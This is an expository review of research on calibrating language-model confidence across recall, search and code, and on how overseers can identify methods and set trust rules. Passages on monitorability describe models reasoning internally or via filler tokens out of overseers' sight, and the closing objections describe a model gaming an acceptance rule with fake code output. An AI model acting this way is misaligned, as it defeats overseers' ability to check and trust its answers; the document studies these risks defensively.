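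In a 7-billion-parameter model, the plain Brier reward raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 61.1% to 65.2%, but lowered it from 54.8% to 48.7% on HotpotQA, the other question set used in training. On SimpleQA Verified, which was not used in training, the same model's accuracy fell from 40.7% to 24.4%. A developer who tested only on Natural Questions would have missed both drops.

Xuan and colleagues trained their agents with a local search engine and also tested them with live web search. They report that agents trained with their reward were still better calibrated than agents trained only for right answers. The two groups' accuracy differed by less than a point in all three models tested. This is evidence that the calibration benefit persists when the search engine changes, but the agents were still using the same method, searching for text and reading it.

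They also used the reward to train a code agent. Its ECE was 57 points on AIME 2024 and 6 on the easier MATH-500 problems, compared with 69 and 15 for an agent trained only for right answers. The code agent was trained separately and used code from the start, so its results show that the reward can work with either tool, but not whether calibration learned with one carries over to the other.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

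*CALIBER*, from the research group Cohere Labs, trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning, with a different target for each.

Suppose a model attempts the same problem eight times and gets it right six times. Before reasoning, all eight attempts start from the same information, so the target confidence for each is 75%, the model's rate of solving the problem. After reasoning, confidence is about whether the particular answer is right, so the target is 100% for the six right answers and 0% for the two wrong ones. The model has no access to the correct target when it states its confidence, so its best policy is to state how often similar answers are right.

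Training both at once from the start did not work well. This kind of reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same problem. All the attempts share one target for the earlier confidence, so their rewards for it hardly differ, and larger differences in the other rewards outweigh these small ones. The researchers therefore first trained only the earlier confidence, for 400 of the 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model.

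On mathematics problems held back from training, this model's later confidence had an ECE of 2.8 points, compared with 21.1 when the same model was trained only for right answers and 9.2 when it was trained with the plain Brier reward. Its accuracy was within a point of that achieved by either alternative. In a 30-billion-parameter model, the new method was hardly better than the plain Brier reward, with an ECE of 2.2 points against 2.9 but a slightly lower AUROC. The researchers also used these problems to choose which stage of training to report, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new problems.

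To test whether matching the targets mattered, the researchers swapped them, training the earlier confidence on single answers and the later one on the success rate. The swap made the smaller model very slightly better calibrated on the training subject, but it made both models worse calibrated on three unfamiliar question sets. The larger model's ECE on TriviaQA was 25.6 points with swapped targets and 11.1 with matched ones.

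Reasoning changed the smaller model's confidence only modestly on the unfamiliar sets, raising it by an average of 5 points when the answer was right and lowering it by an average of 4 when the answer was wrong. The model's final confidence therefore seems to mostly reflect how confident it was before reasoning.

### When a model never tries low confidence

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model does. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that, before any such training, three open models stated confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. Confidence this low was almost as rare when their answers were wrong.

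This slows learning. The researchers prove that, in a simplified model of training, the size of the update to any confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model states it. If a model says "30%" once in a thousand answers, a reward that favours 30% will have little effect on it. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier reward on mathematics problems, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. It had learned to move between a few high confidence values. On one difficult set of problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

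To fix this, they train the model on examples before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model gets 35 of the 50 right, its success rate is 70%, so a right answer gets a target of 85% and a wrong one 35%. The researchers then draw equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the model practises using the whole scale. It learns confidence from all the examples, but learns reasoning only from those with right answers.

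Adding this stage lowered the average ECE of models trained with the Brier reward from 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 points on eight sets of general questions. It also lowered average ECE with four other rewards. The examples alone, before reinforcement learning, lowered the model's average AUROC on general questions from 0.66 to 0.61.

Wang and colleagues' work may also explain a weaker result from Damani and colleagues' earlier study. Qwen3-8B trained with the earlier study's reward still had an ECE of 23 points on HotpotQA, compared with 36 after ordinary training. A narrow range of starting confidences could be the reason, though neither study tested this directly.

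### Teaching a model to state its internal signal

Another approach takes the training target from inside the model. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations between its reasoning and its answer as input. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 17.8 points, compared with 1.5 for the probe.

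An outside user usually can't run a probe, so the researchers used theirs to produce training examples. In one example, the model had answered with 85% confidence that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture, when it was actually Glasgow. The probe gave York 66%, so the researchers changed 85% to 66% in both the reasoning and the final line but kept the wrong answer. They then trained the base version of the model on 10,000 such examples, all from TriviaQA.

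On three other sets of factual questions, the new model had an average ECE of 11.3 points, compared with 54.2 for the original, and an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.72. A recalibration map fitted on TriviaQA did slightly better than the new model on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 1.3 points, but its ECE on the other sets was 27.4 points. For unfamiliar factual questions, changing the confidence the model states worked considerably better than correcting it afterwards.

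The source of the target mattered too. When the researchers replaced the probe's score with the model's measured success rate on each question, the ECE on the other sets was 22.7 points, even though the success rates were more accurate. They suggest that a success rate partly reflects things the model can't detect in its own activations, which it can memorise for the training questions but can't apply to new ones.

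A probe can only use information that the activations contain. This one mostly distinguished questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't. Its AUROC for telling right from wrong among several answers to the same TriviaQA question was only about 0.65. In a multiple-choice test with the options in four different orders, the model sometimes chose the same wrong answer every time. The probe's average confidence in those answers was 67%, and every other confidence measure tested was about as high or higher. Like the small models that Yax and colleagues trained, this model could not detect the errors it made consistently.

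### From one method to another

Learned calibration carries over to new subjects to some extent. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured how often answers were right at each level of agreement. If answers that matched eight times out of ten were right 35% of the time in the academic set, the model learned to state about 35% confidence for such questions.

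GPT-4.1-mini's ECE then fell from 23 to 18 points on medical questions and from 33 to 20 on legal ones, though it had trained on neither. Agreement is a poor training signal for questions about common misconceptions, and on TruthfulQA, which consists of such questions, ECE rose from 10 to 18 points, although AUROC improved.

Training models to state their confidence in single answers did not reliably improve their performance on a second task, in which they saw two questions and chose the one they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on the second task did not reliably improve their stated confidence in single answers either. Training on both tasks helped more, and GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell to 15 points on both medical and legal questions.

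Steyvers and colleagues limited every answer to a letter, a number or a short phrase, so the models apparently answered from recall. If a skill doesn't transfer reliably between two ways of asking about recalled answers, we can't assume it transfers from recall to web search.

Two of the other studies come closer to testing across methods. Damani and colleagues trained one model on questions with supplied passages and tested it on trivia, mathematics and science without passages. They trained another on mathematics and tested it on trivia, science and questions with passages. *CALIBER* used mathematics for training and factual questions for testing. The table gives the ECE, in points, on the unfamiliar questions.

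| Study and model | Trained on | Tested on | Reward for right answers only | Reward for calibration too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, 7B | Questions with passages | Six other sets | 46 | 21 |
| Damani and colleagues, 7B | Mathematics | Five other sets | 49 | 25 |
| *CALIBER*, 7B | Mathematics | TriviaQA | 32 | 8 |
| *CALIBER*, 30B | Mathematics | TriviaQA | 42 | 11 |
| *CALIBER*, 7B | Mathematics | SimpleQA | 79 | 30 |
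| *CALIBER*, 30B | Mathematics | SimpleQA | 94 | 40 |

In every row, the model learned something about its confidence that also helped on different material. Lower confidence on every answer can't fully explain this, because AUROC also rose. For the model trained with passages, AUROC on the other sets was 0.68, compared with 0.50 after ordinary training.

But calibration remained much better on the kind of question used in training. The same model had an ECE of 3 points on questions with passages and 21 on the rest. An overseer who checked its confidence on questions with passages and then relied on it for the others would be badly misled. The change of method may not have caused this gap, because the subjects and difficulty also changed. The models also reasoned step by step in all of these tests, so the results don't show what happens when a model trained to judge its reasoning answers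 immediately from memory.

None of these studies trained an agent with search and tested it with code, or the reverse. Liu and colleagues, who trained on bad passages, also tested only with passages. Xi and colleagues' probe, trained on trivia, still ranked answers usefully on MATH-500, but its probabilities no longer matched the model's accuracy. A search agent that learned to be more cautious might likewise still rank its answers well after switching to code, but state far too little confidence in programs that usually work. To find out, researchers would have to train an agent with one tool, give it the other on questions that suit both, and measure its ECE and AUROC separately for each tool.

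## Can an overseer tell which method produced an answer?

An overseer who wants to allow for differences between methods has to know which method the model used. The overseer can learn part of this from the system's log, which can record which documents the system supplied, what the model searched for, which code ran and what it returned, and how much the model wrote before it answered.

A log of the model's searches and code runs can't show how the model got from the results to its answer. If the model searches for the day of the week Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, receives a page that gives the day as Sunday, and answers "Sunday", it may have copied the day from the page. Or it may have remembered the day and would have given the same answer if the page had been blank. Similarly, a model can run a program and then give an answer that doesn't depend on the output.

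A search log doesn't show whether an answer came from a page or from memory, which matters when the mix of the two changes. Suppose a model searches before every answer and always states 90% confidence. Its answers are right 85% of the time when it takes them from a page and 60% of the time when it takes them from memory. If 80% of its answers come from pages, its overall accuracy is 80%. If a new version takes only 40% from pages, overall accuracy falls to 70%, although the log still shows a search before every answer.

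### Explanations that don't match the computation

A model's own account of its method can be false even when its answer is right, although it looks like better evidence than a list of searches. Anthropic researchers traced a simple case in Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on the company's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They identified features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable ideas, and followed how these features influenced one another.

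To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together they produced 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. But the researchers traced the answer to the same two paths as before. Their explanation is that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learns to do arithmetic through whatever internal changes improve its answers.

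The model gave this explanation after it had answered. Reasoning written before an answer can affect that answer, because the model takes its own earlier text as input and can use the steps. But that text may still leave out whatever determined the answer.

The researchers also found the addition features where an overseer would expect recall. In one citation, the model had to supply the publication year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It predicted 1995, in effect by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

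A model that answers at once may still have done some calculation. When a log shows no tools, documents or written reasoning, an overseer can call the method recall, but the absence of visible steps doesn't establish that the model simply remembered the answer.

### Hard problems without visible steps

Recent models can solve much harder problems internally than adding two small numbers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a weakening of several properties that help overseers follow what a system is doing.

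One of the institute's tests used mathematics problems and allowed no written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks, again without a written chain of thought (CoT). On competition mathematics, GPT-5.5 was right 39% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 77%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 64% and 89%. The researchers' best guess is that GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes.

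That guess is very rough. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, so the researchers had to invent 10 sets of longer tasks and assume it would fail them all. Without that assumption, their main estimate was 2.5 hours. The model's ability was also uneven. It solved only 15% of KenKen number-grid puzzles without writing anything down.

High scores without written reasoning don't prove that a model reasoned internally, because it could have remembered some of the answers. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* takes its tasks from an earlier study and acknowledges that some of them test factual recall. Many others need reasoning, so the scores probably reflect both recall and reasoning.

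A further experiment with GPT-6 Astra suggests that text with no reasoning in it can still help a model. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition problem, accuracy rose by about 12 points. The extra tokens presumably let the model do more computation, but an overseer reading them would see only a list of numbers.

These abilities seem to come partly from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models are better at reasoning without written steps when their base model is better at predicting text, and that some changes in model design also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of the link with text prediction. Since developers try to improve text prediction anyway, hidden reasoning will probably become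 more common.

OpenAI's researchers also found that a model can get better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning through reinforcement learning or training on model-written text. So if a step doesn't appear there, an overseer can't assume the model skipped it.

Written reasoning is still informative. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study listed by the ICML conference, found that monitoring a model's reasoning worked better than monitoring its actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. But the study focused mainly on detecting misbehaviour. Reasoning could reveal a plan to cheat on a test without showing whether the model remembered a date or worked it out.

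### Removing or changing the supplied text

An overseer who can rerun the model can learn more than the log shows, for example by removing the supplied document and repeating the question several times. If the answer changes consistently, the document probably influenced the original answer. If it stays the same, the model could answer from memory, but it may still have used the document the first time.

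This inconclusive result is likely to be common. In the TriviaQA test by Xie, Liu and Yao, Qwen3 30B answered 73.0% of questions correctly without a passage and 83.1% with one. These figures add up to 156.1%, so it must have answered at least 56.1% of the questions correctly both times. For at least two thirds of the answers it got right with a passage, then, an overseer could not have told where the answer came from by removing the passage.

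Changing the document can show more clearly whether an answer came from the document or from the model's memory. In an example from *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025), a passage places the Space Needle in Seattle, and the researchers replace "Seattle" with "New York". A model that then answers "New York" almost certainly got it from the passage, because its memory would have supplied Seattle. To make the model answer from memory instead, they replace the city with a hyphen.

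The same idea could work for tools. An overseer could make the calendar function return "Tuesday" for the Apollo 11 landing and check whether the model gives that answer. The overseer wouldn't need to test every answer, because a sample of questions would give a rough estimate of how often the model follows its sources. Repeating the test after an update could reveal a shift like the one from 80% to 40% in the earlier example.

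However, changing the text creates a conflict with the model's memory. If "Seattle" in a passage is replaced with "New York" and the model still answers "Seattle", it may have answered from memory because the new text conflicted with it, even though it would have copied "Seattle" from the original passage. Such tests therefore partly measure how a model resolves conflicts, rather than where its answer normally comes from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) criticise earlier studies for this reason in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*.

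### Cutting the reasoning short

A similar test can show whether a model needed its written reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at different points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They also trained probes to predict each model's final answer from its activations, and had a separate model read the reasoning so far and judge whether it had reached an answer.

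The questions came from a corrected version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and from the hardest part of GPQA. On MMLU, the researchers could often predict the final answer near the start of the reasoning, well before the text revealed it. On GPQA, the early predictions were much less accurate and improved as the model wrote more.

The table compares how quickly the text revealed the final answer with how quickly the other two predictions improved. A value near 0 means the rates were about the same, as we would expect if the model was working out its answer in the text.

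| Model | Questions | Text compared with probe | Text compared with forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues suggest that MMLU questions mainly need recall. A log would show step-by-step reasoning for these answers, although many were probably closer to recall. When the researchers stopped the reasoning as soon as a probe was confident, they saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy, which supports this interpretation. The GPQA figures for GPT-OSS also show that the text can lag behind the model's answer even on hard questions.

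Reasoning that doesn't change the answer can still make confidence more accurate, as it did in experiments by Yoon and colleagues. One possible reason is that backtracking and sudden realisations seem to reflect real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues found them almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially. An overseer who learns that a model settled on its answer early should therefore still consider the rest of the reasoning when judging its confidence.

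### Rewording the question

Rewording a question can help show whether a model remembered an answer or calculated it. An overseer could ask for the weekday of 20 July 1969 without mentioning Apollo 11, and then for the weekday of 23 August 1969, when nothing so famous happened. A model that knows the weekday of the landing but often fails on ordinary dates probably remembered it. If it also gets ordinary dates right, it can do the calculation, though it may still have answered the question about the landing from memory.

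Changing only the wording is a weaker test than changing the date. A model that has learned a fact well can recall it however someone asks, so a stable answer doesn't rule out memory. If the answer changes, the new wording may have been harder to understand.

Rewording a question might also disturb the signals inside the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that models' internal representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance. If that is right, a model could seem to lack knowledge of a fact only because the question was phrased in an unfamiliar way.

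### Probing for the source

Researchers can also use probes to look for the source of an answer directly. Brink and colleagues created examples where a model had only one source available. They tested whether the model could supply a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in for the model to read.

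Researchers trained probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to distinguish names the models remembered from names they read. The best probes had F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.96. The F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. Classifiers that saw only the words of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording revealed some of the difference but not most of it. The probes were also 92% to 99% accurate on two other question sets.

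Knowing which source a model used could help an overseer find errors. When a model used the wrong source, its error rate rose by up to 70%. But using the right source didn't guarantee a correct answer.

These examples were cleaner than ordinary use, where the answer is often both in the document and in the model's memory. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that the output can then look the same whichever source the model used. They compared the activations of each of nine models with and without a Wikipedia passage in the prompt, and used the difference to try to tell whether the model had seen that passage in training.

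Their classifiers had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.95, while methods based on the probability of the text reached only 0.55 to 0.60. However, the passages labeled as seen dated from before March 2017, and those labeled as unseen from after February 2018. The models came out in 2024, so they may well have seen many of the later passages too. The classifiers might partly have been detecting the passages' age. Comparing passages on similar topics changed the results little in three models, but the signal collapsed on another benchmark.

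Even a perfect version of this test would show only that a model could have remembered the passage. Yu and colleagues stress that their method can't prove which source a model used for a particular answer.

Outside users of closed models generally can't run probes, but they can repeat a question or change a document they supplied. If the company runs the web search on its own servers, users may not be able to replace a page to see whether the answer changes.

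## Should overseers apply different trust rules to different methods?

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and states 80% confidence in each. It computes 600 of them with code, and 540 of those (90%) are right. It finds the other 400 by web search, and 260 of those (65%) are right. That makes 800 right answers, so the system is calibrated overall, although it is underconfident with code and overconfident with search.

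Now suppose users ask different questions, and the system gives 200 answers by code and 800 by search. If each method is as accurate as before, 180 + 520 = 700 answers are right. Accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70% although the model hasn't changed, and the stated confidence is still 80%.

If a check always catches an error, an overseer who loses 1 unit by checking an answer and 4 units by accepting a wrong one should accept only answers with more than a 75% chance of being right. This overseer should therefore accept the code answers and check the search answers, both before and after the shift.

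| Rule | Loss with 600 by code, 400 by search | Loss with 200 by code, 800 by search |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 800 | 1,200 |
| Check every answer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accept code, check search | 640 | 880 |

After the shift, an overseer who trusts the 80% confidence does worse than one who ignores it and checks everything. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because every answer has the same confidence, so any threshold accepts all or none. A single recalibration map has the same limitation, since it turns every 80% into the same new number.

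### What each rule needs and how it fails

An overseer has roughly four kinds of rule to choose from.

| Rule | What the overseer needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all answers | Past answers with known outcomes | The mix of methods changes |
| A threshold or map for each method | Known outcomes for every method, and a record of which method the model used | Accuracy changes within a method, or a method has too few answers |
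| Features such as source quality or test results | Features that are visible before the outcome and predict errors | The feature measures something other than what matters |
| Independent checking that ignores confidence | A second source of evidence, and the money to use it | The check repeats the original error |

One threshold needs the least data and works well if the system has one method or a steady mix of them.

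To set a separate threshold for each method, the overseer only has to know the confidence level at which that method's answers become accurate enough to accept. A separate map for each method takes more data, but it converts stated confidence into a probability of being right, which remains useful if the loss from an error changes. In the example, the maps would convert 80% confidence into 90% for code and 65% for search. If the loss from a wrong answer rose to 20 units, an answer would need a 95% chance of being right to be accepted, and the overseer would know at once to check the code answers too.

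In both versions, an overseer who accepts all the code answers and checks only the search answers stops learning whether the code answers are still 90% right. To find out, the overseer also has to check a random sample of the code answers. A sample of 100 would show their accuracy to within about 6 percentage points.

Rules based on features can do better than rules based on method alone. Suppose half of the 400 search answers came from official sources and were right 85% of the time, while the other half were right 45% of the time. If the overseer accepts the answers from official sources as well as the code answers, the loss falls from 640 to 560. But a feature can mislead. For example, a test may check only whether a program works, so a rule fitted on test results could accept a program that works but lets an attacker in. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models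 for Code* (2026) notes that most earlier work on confidence in code has examined whether the code works, not whether it is secure.

Independent checking avoids having to interpret the model's confidence, but it takes more work. An engineer's online post, *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, describes a version that takes little effort. The user first turns web search off and asks the model a simple question on the topic. If the model can't answer, the user doesn't trust it on that topic. If it can, the user turns search on and asks the real question several times in separate conversations. The closer the answers are to one another, the more the user trusts them.

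The engineer tried this on four models and eight sports leagues, asking for the total playing time in a season. Agreement between a model's answers tracked accuracy closely, while stated confidence did not. For a Finnish women's basketball league, however, ChatGPT-5-mini repeatedly guessed too many games, so its answers agreed but were wrong. The first step should exclude such topics, but that also means giving up on search where the model's memory is weakest, and weak memory is often why people turn search on. Grok 4.2 Fast also searched on 3 of 16 questions about 2025 after being told not to. The test covered only one kind of question and eight leagues, so the procedure needs more testing before overseers rely on it.

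### Calibration within overlapping groups

Fitting a separate map for each method gets complicated when an answer belongs to several groups, as it often does. For example, an answer about a drug dose may come from a search, concern medicine and follow long reasoning, and the maps for those three groups may give it different confidence levels.

Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, developed a standard for this situation. Their concern was fairness. A risk score can be accurate on average while being systematically wrong about some part of the population. Multicalibration requires the score to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, even if the groups overlap:

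Pr(correct | confidence = p, answer is in group g) = p, for every p and every g

In practice, the errors have to be small, though they can be larger for small groups. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) points out that the problem is trivial when the groups don't overlap, because one can calibrate each group separately.

The usual algorithm finds the group and confidence level with the largest error, weighted by the number of answers, corrects the confidence there, and repeats. Suppose the groups in the example are code, search and medicine. Of the 400 search answers, 100 are medical, and only 50 of those are right. Some code answers are also medical, but they are right 90% of the time, like the other code answers.

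1. The largest error is in the search group, so the algorithm lowers all 400 search answers from 80% to 65%.
2. It raises the code answers from 80% to 90%.
3. Among the answers now at 65%, the medical ones are right only 50% of the time, so it lowers those to 50%.
4. The 300 search answers still at 65% include 210 right ones, so it raises them to 70%.

The last step was necessary because correcting the medical answers had left confidence too low on the other search answers. Each correction lowers the Brier score on the data used for fitting, so the process eventually stops. Here the first two corrections lower it from 0.160 to 0.145, and the last two to 0.142.

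#### Applications to language models

In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to four fairly small language models and six question sets. They needed to sort the questions into groups, since ordinary questions don't come with them. They did this by clustering questions with similar meanings or by having a model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it concerned mathematics.

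The basic algorithm overfitted, meaning that it learned chance patterns in the data used to fit it. On all six question sets, it had a worse average Brier score on new answers than a simple correction applied to all answers alike. Detommaso and colleagues then changed the algorithm to correct larger sets of answers at a time and to stop when further corrections no longer helped on separate data. This version beat the better of two ordinary corrections on four of the six sets, but by less than 0.004 each time.

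Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, reached a similarly cautious conclusion after running multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tables, images and text. Models that were already calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too, and ordinary recalibration sometimes did nearly as well as multicalibration with much less effort. Multicalibration helped more with large image and language models and when there was plenty of data. But the groups in the study were based on features such as race, sex and income, and there is no particular reason to expect the same results when answers are grouped by whether the AI used search or code.

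*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) comes closest to applying this approach to methods. It groups answers by topic and by what happened in the written reasoning, such as whether the model expressed uncertainty, revised a claim or checked a step. A second model reads the reasoning and assigns these labels.

One of their results closely resembles the 1,000-answer example. After correction by topic, Qwen3-8B's computer-security answers with 70–80% confidence seemed well calibrated, with average confidence of 76.1% and accuracy of 74.7%. But among answers whose reasoning covered several plausible options, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups. The groups were small, with 53 answers in the second and apparently 34 in the first, but the difference is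 too large to be due to chance.

The table gives Brier scores on new answers from the same model.

| Questions | No correction | One map for all | Correction by topic | By topic and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement came from the single map. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the score by another 4.5% to 15%, which is worthwhile if the labels are easy to get. Correcting by reasoning group alone also improved calibration within topics, even though the algorithm wasn't given the topics. The way the model reasoned therefore provided information about its errors beyond what the question's topic provided.

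All these answers came from one small model reasoning step by step, so the study compares kinds of reasoning rather than comparing recall with search or code. An overseer could easily apply the same algorithm to those methods by defining groups that can overlap, such as "searched the web", "ran code" and "used more than three documents".

### How finely should an overseer divide the methods?

Broad groups can hide differences like those in the computer-security answers. A "tool use" group would put the code answers and the search answers back together. Even a "search" group would combine live web search with search of an old copy of Wikipedia. Xuan and colleagues found that these two gave very different accuracy at almost the same confidence.

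Dividing answers into narrow groups quickly leaves too few in each to measure accuracy precisely. With 400 search answers, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the overseer can be fairly sure that it is below 75%. With 20 answers, the margin is about 21 points. The overseer needs roughly 90 answers in each group to tell 65% from 75%. Dividing 1,000 answers by four methods, five subjects and ten levels of confidence creates 200 groups, with an average of five answers in each.

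*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) fits a separate calibration map for each combination of model, task, confidence score and measure of correctness. Separating by method as well would multiply the number of maps.

A standard statistical compromise is to estimate a small group's accuracy partly from the larger group that contains it. Suppose search answers are right 65% of the time overall, and an overseer starts each new kind of search with 30 imaginary earlier answers at that accuracy. If 8 of the first 10 real answers are right, the estimate is (8 + 19.5) / 40, or 69%, and the overseer keeps checking. If 80 of the first 100 are right, the estimate is 77%, and the overseer can start to accept them. The choice of 30 is a judgement about how much kinds of search differ.

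Overseers can also use data from several groups to learn how a few examples from one group should change its correction. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) describes a method that trains a separate model to use a few samples from a group to estimate how accurate the group's answers are above each confidence threshold. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) warns that someone could misuse such adjustments to make confidence less reliable for a chosen group of people.

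An overseer who keeps looking will always find more groups of answers with bad calibration. Hansen and colleagues point out that the set of all wrong answers is such a group for any imperfect model, but an overseer can't use it, because membership depends on whether the answer is right. A useful group has to be recognisable before anyone knows that.

Fedorova and colleagues suggest two reasons to include a group. Errors in the group may matter for outside reasons, as in medicine, or the group may reveal errors that the existing groups miss. They prove that, with the usual kind of algorithm, adding groups can improve the Brier score only if they reveal such errors, and even then the score may not improve. This suggests that an overseer could start with a few broad divisions of methods, such as recall, reasoning, search and executed code, and split one only when its parts differ in accuracy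 at the same confidence on data not used to choose the split.

### The case for separate rules, and the objections

The case for separate rules rests mainly on evidence that the same confidence score can correspond to different levels of accuracy under different methods. For example, a correction fitted to Mistral's confidence in answers from memory made its confidence less accurate once it had read three batches of passages. It is also often easy to record which method the AI used. Separate rules can also stay accurate when the mix of methods changes, which is likely whenever a company changes its product or gains new users.

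One objection is that a method's accuracy may only reflect how hard its questions are. If code gets the easy questions, its 90% accuracy may have little to do with code, and a rule based on that figure can fail when the routing changes. Suppose the company also sends 400 easy questions to search, which gets 90% of them right. Search is now right on 620 of 800 questions, or 77.5%, so its answers are worth accepting and the old rule wastes effort on checking them. Overseers can address this by refitting the rules after every change in routing and, where a decent measure of difficulty exists, grouping answers by difficulty as well as by method.

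Models also change quickly, and a rule may be out of date before the overseer has enough data to fit it. But a single threshold goes out of date too, and the overseer is less likely to notice if accuracy rises for one method and falls for another. It is sensible to treat a new version as a small group that uses data from the old one to supplement its own, and to check more of its answers at first. A rarely used method may never produce enough answers to fit a separate map before the next version arrives. In that case, it is safer to use the lowest accuracy found for any similar method than the overall average.

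Real systems mix methods within one answer. A model might search for a launch date, add four days from memory and check the weekday with code. Overlapping groups partly solve this, because the answer can count as both a search answer and a code answer. But they don't show which step decided the answer, and a log may not either. A method label is still useful if it predicts errors. Fedorova and colleagues make the same argument about written reasoning, whose features can improve a correction even if the reasoning doesn't accurately describe the computation.

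The most serious objection is that a model could choose its method to get its answers trusted. If an overseer accepts every answer that comes with executed code, a model trained to get its answers accepted could learn to write a program that just prints "Sunday". The log would show code and a definite result, even though the program had checked nothing. Answers that the code actually computed would still be 90% right, but guesses would make up a growing share of the answers that come with code.

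Developers can reduce this risk by rewarding right answers instead of accepted ones, and by keeping the overseer's rule out of training. Fedorova and colleagues never use their corrected scores as a reward, so their procedure gives the model no new incentive to change its reasoning. Random checks would reveal any fall in the accuracy of code answers. An overseer could also require evidence that is harder to fake, such as a program that still gives the right weekday for other dates. None of these measures is guaranteed to work. Detommaso and colleagues note that their own guarantee holds only for questions drawn like those used for fitting, not for questions designed to defeat it. Nor does it cover answers from a model that has learned to exploit the rule. For high-stakes decisions, overseers should therefore use the method mainly to justify extra checks, and be cautious about using it to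 justify fewer.

### Using confidence to choose the next method

An overseer can accept an answer, check it, or have the model try again by a slower method. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested the third option with three open models on seven question sets. Each model first answered directly, then answered again with step-by-step reasoning if its confidence was below a threshold.

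With thresholds chosen on separate questions, this approach used reasoning on 25–30% fewer questions at about the same accuracy as always reasoning. The reduction was largest on questions about common sense and general knowledge. Reasoning could rarely be skipped on school mathematics, because direct answers were usually wrong. A perfect gate, which used reasoning only when the direct answer was wrong, would have made GPT-OSS-20B about 5% more accurate while using reasoning on fewer than half of the questions.

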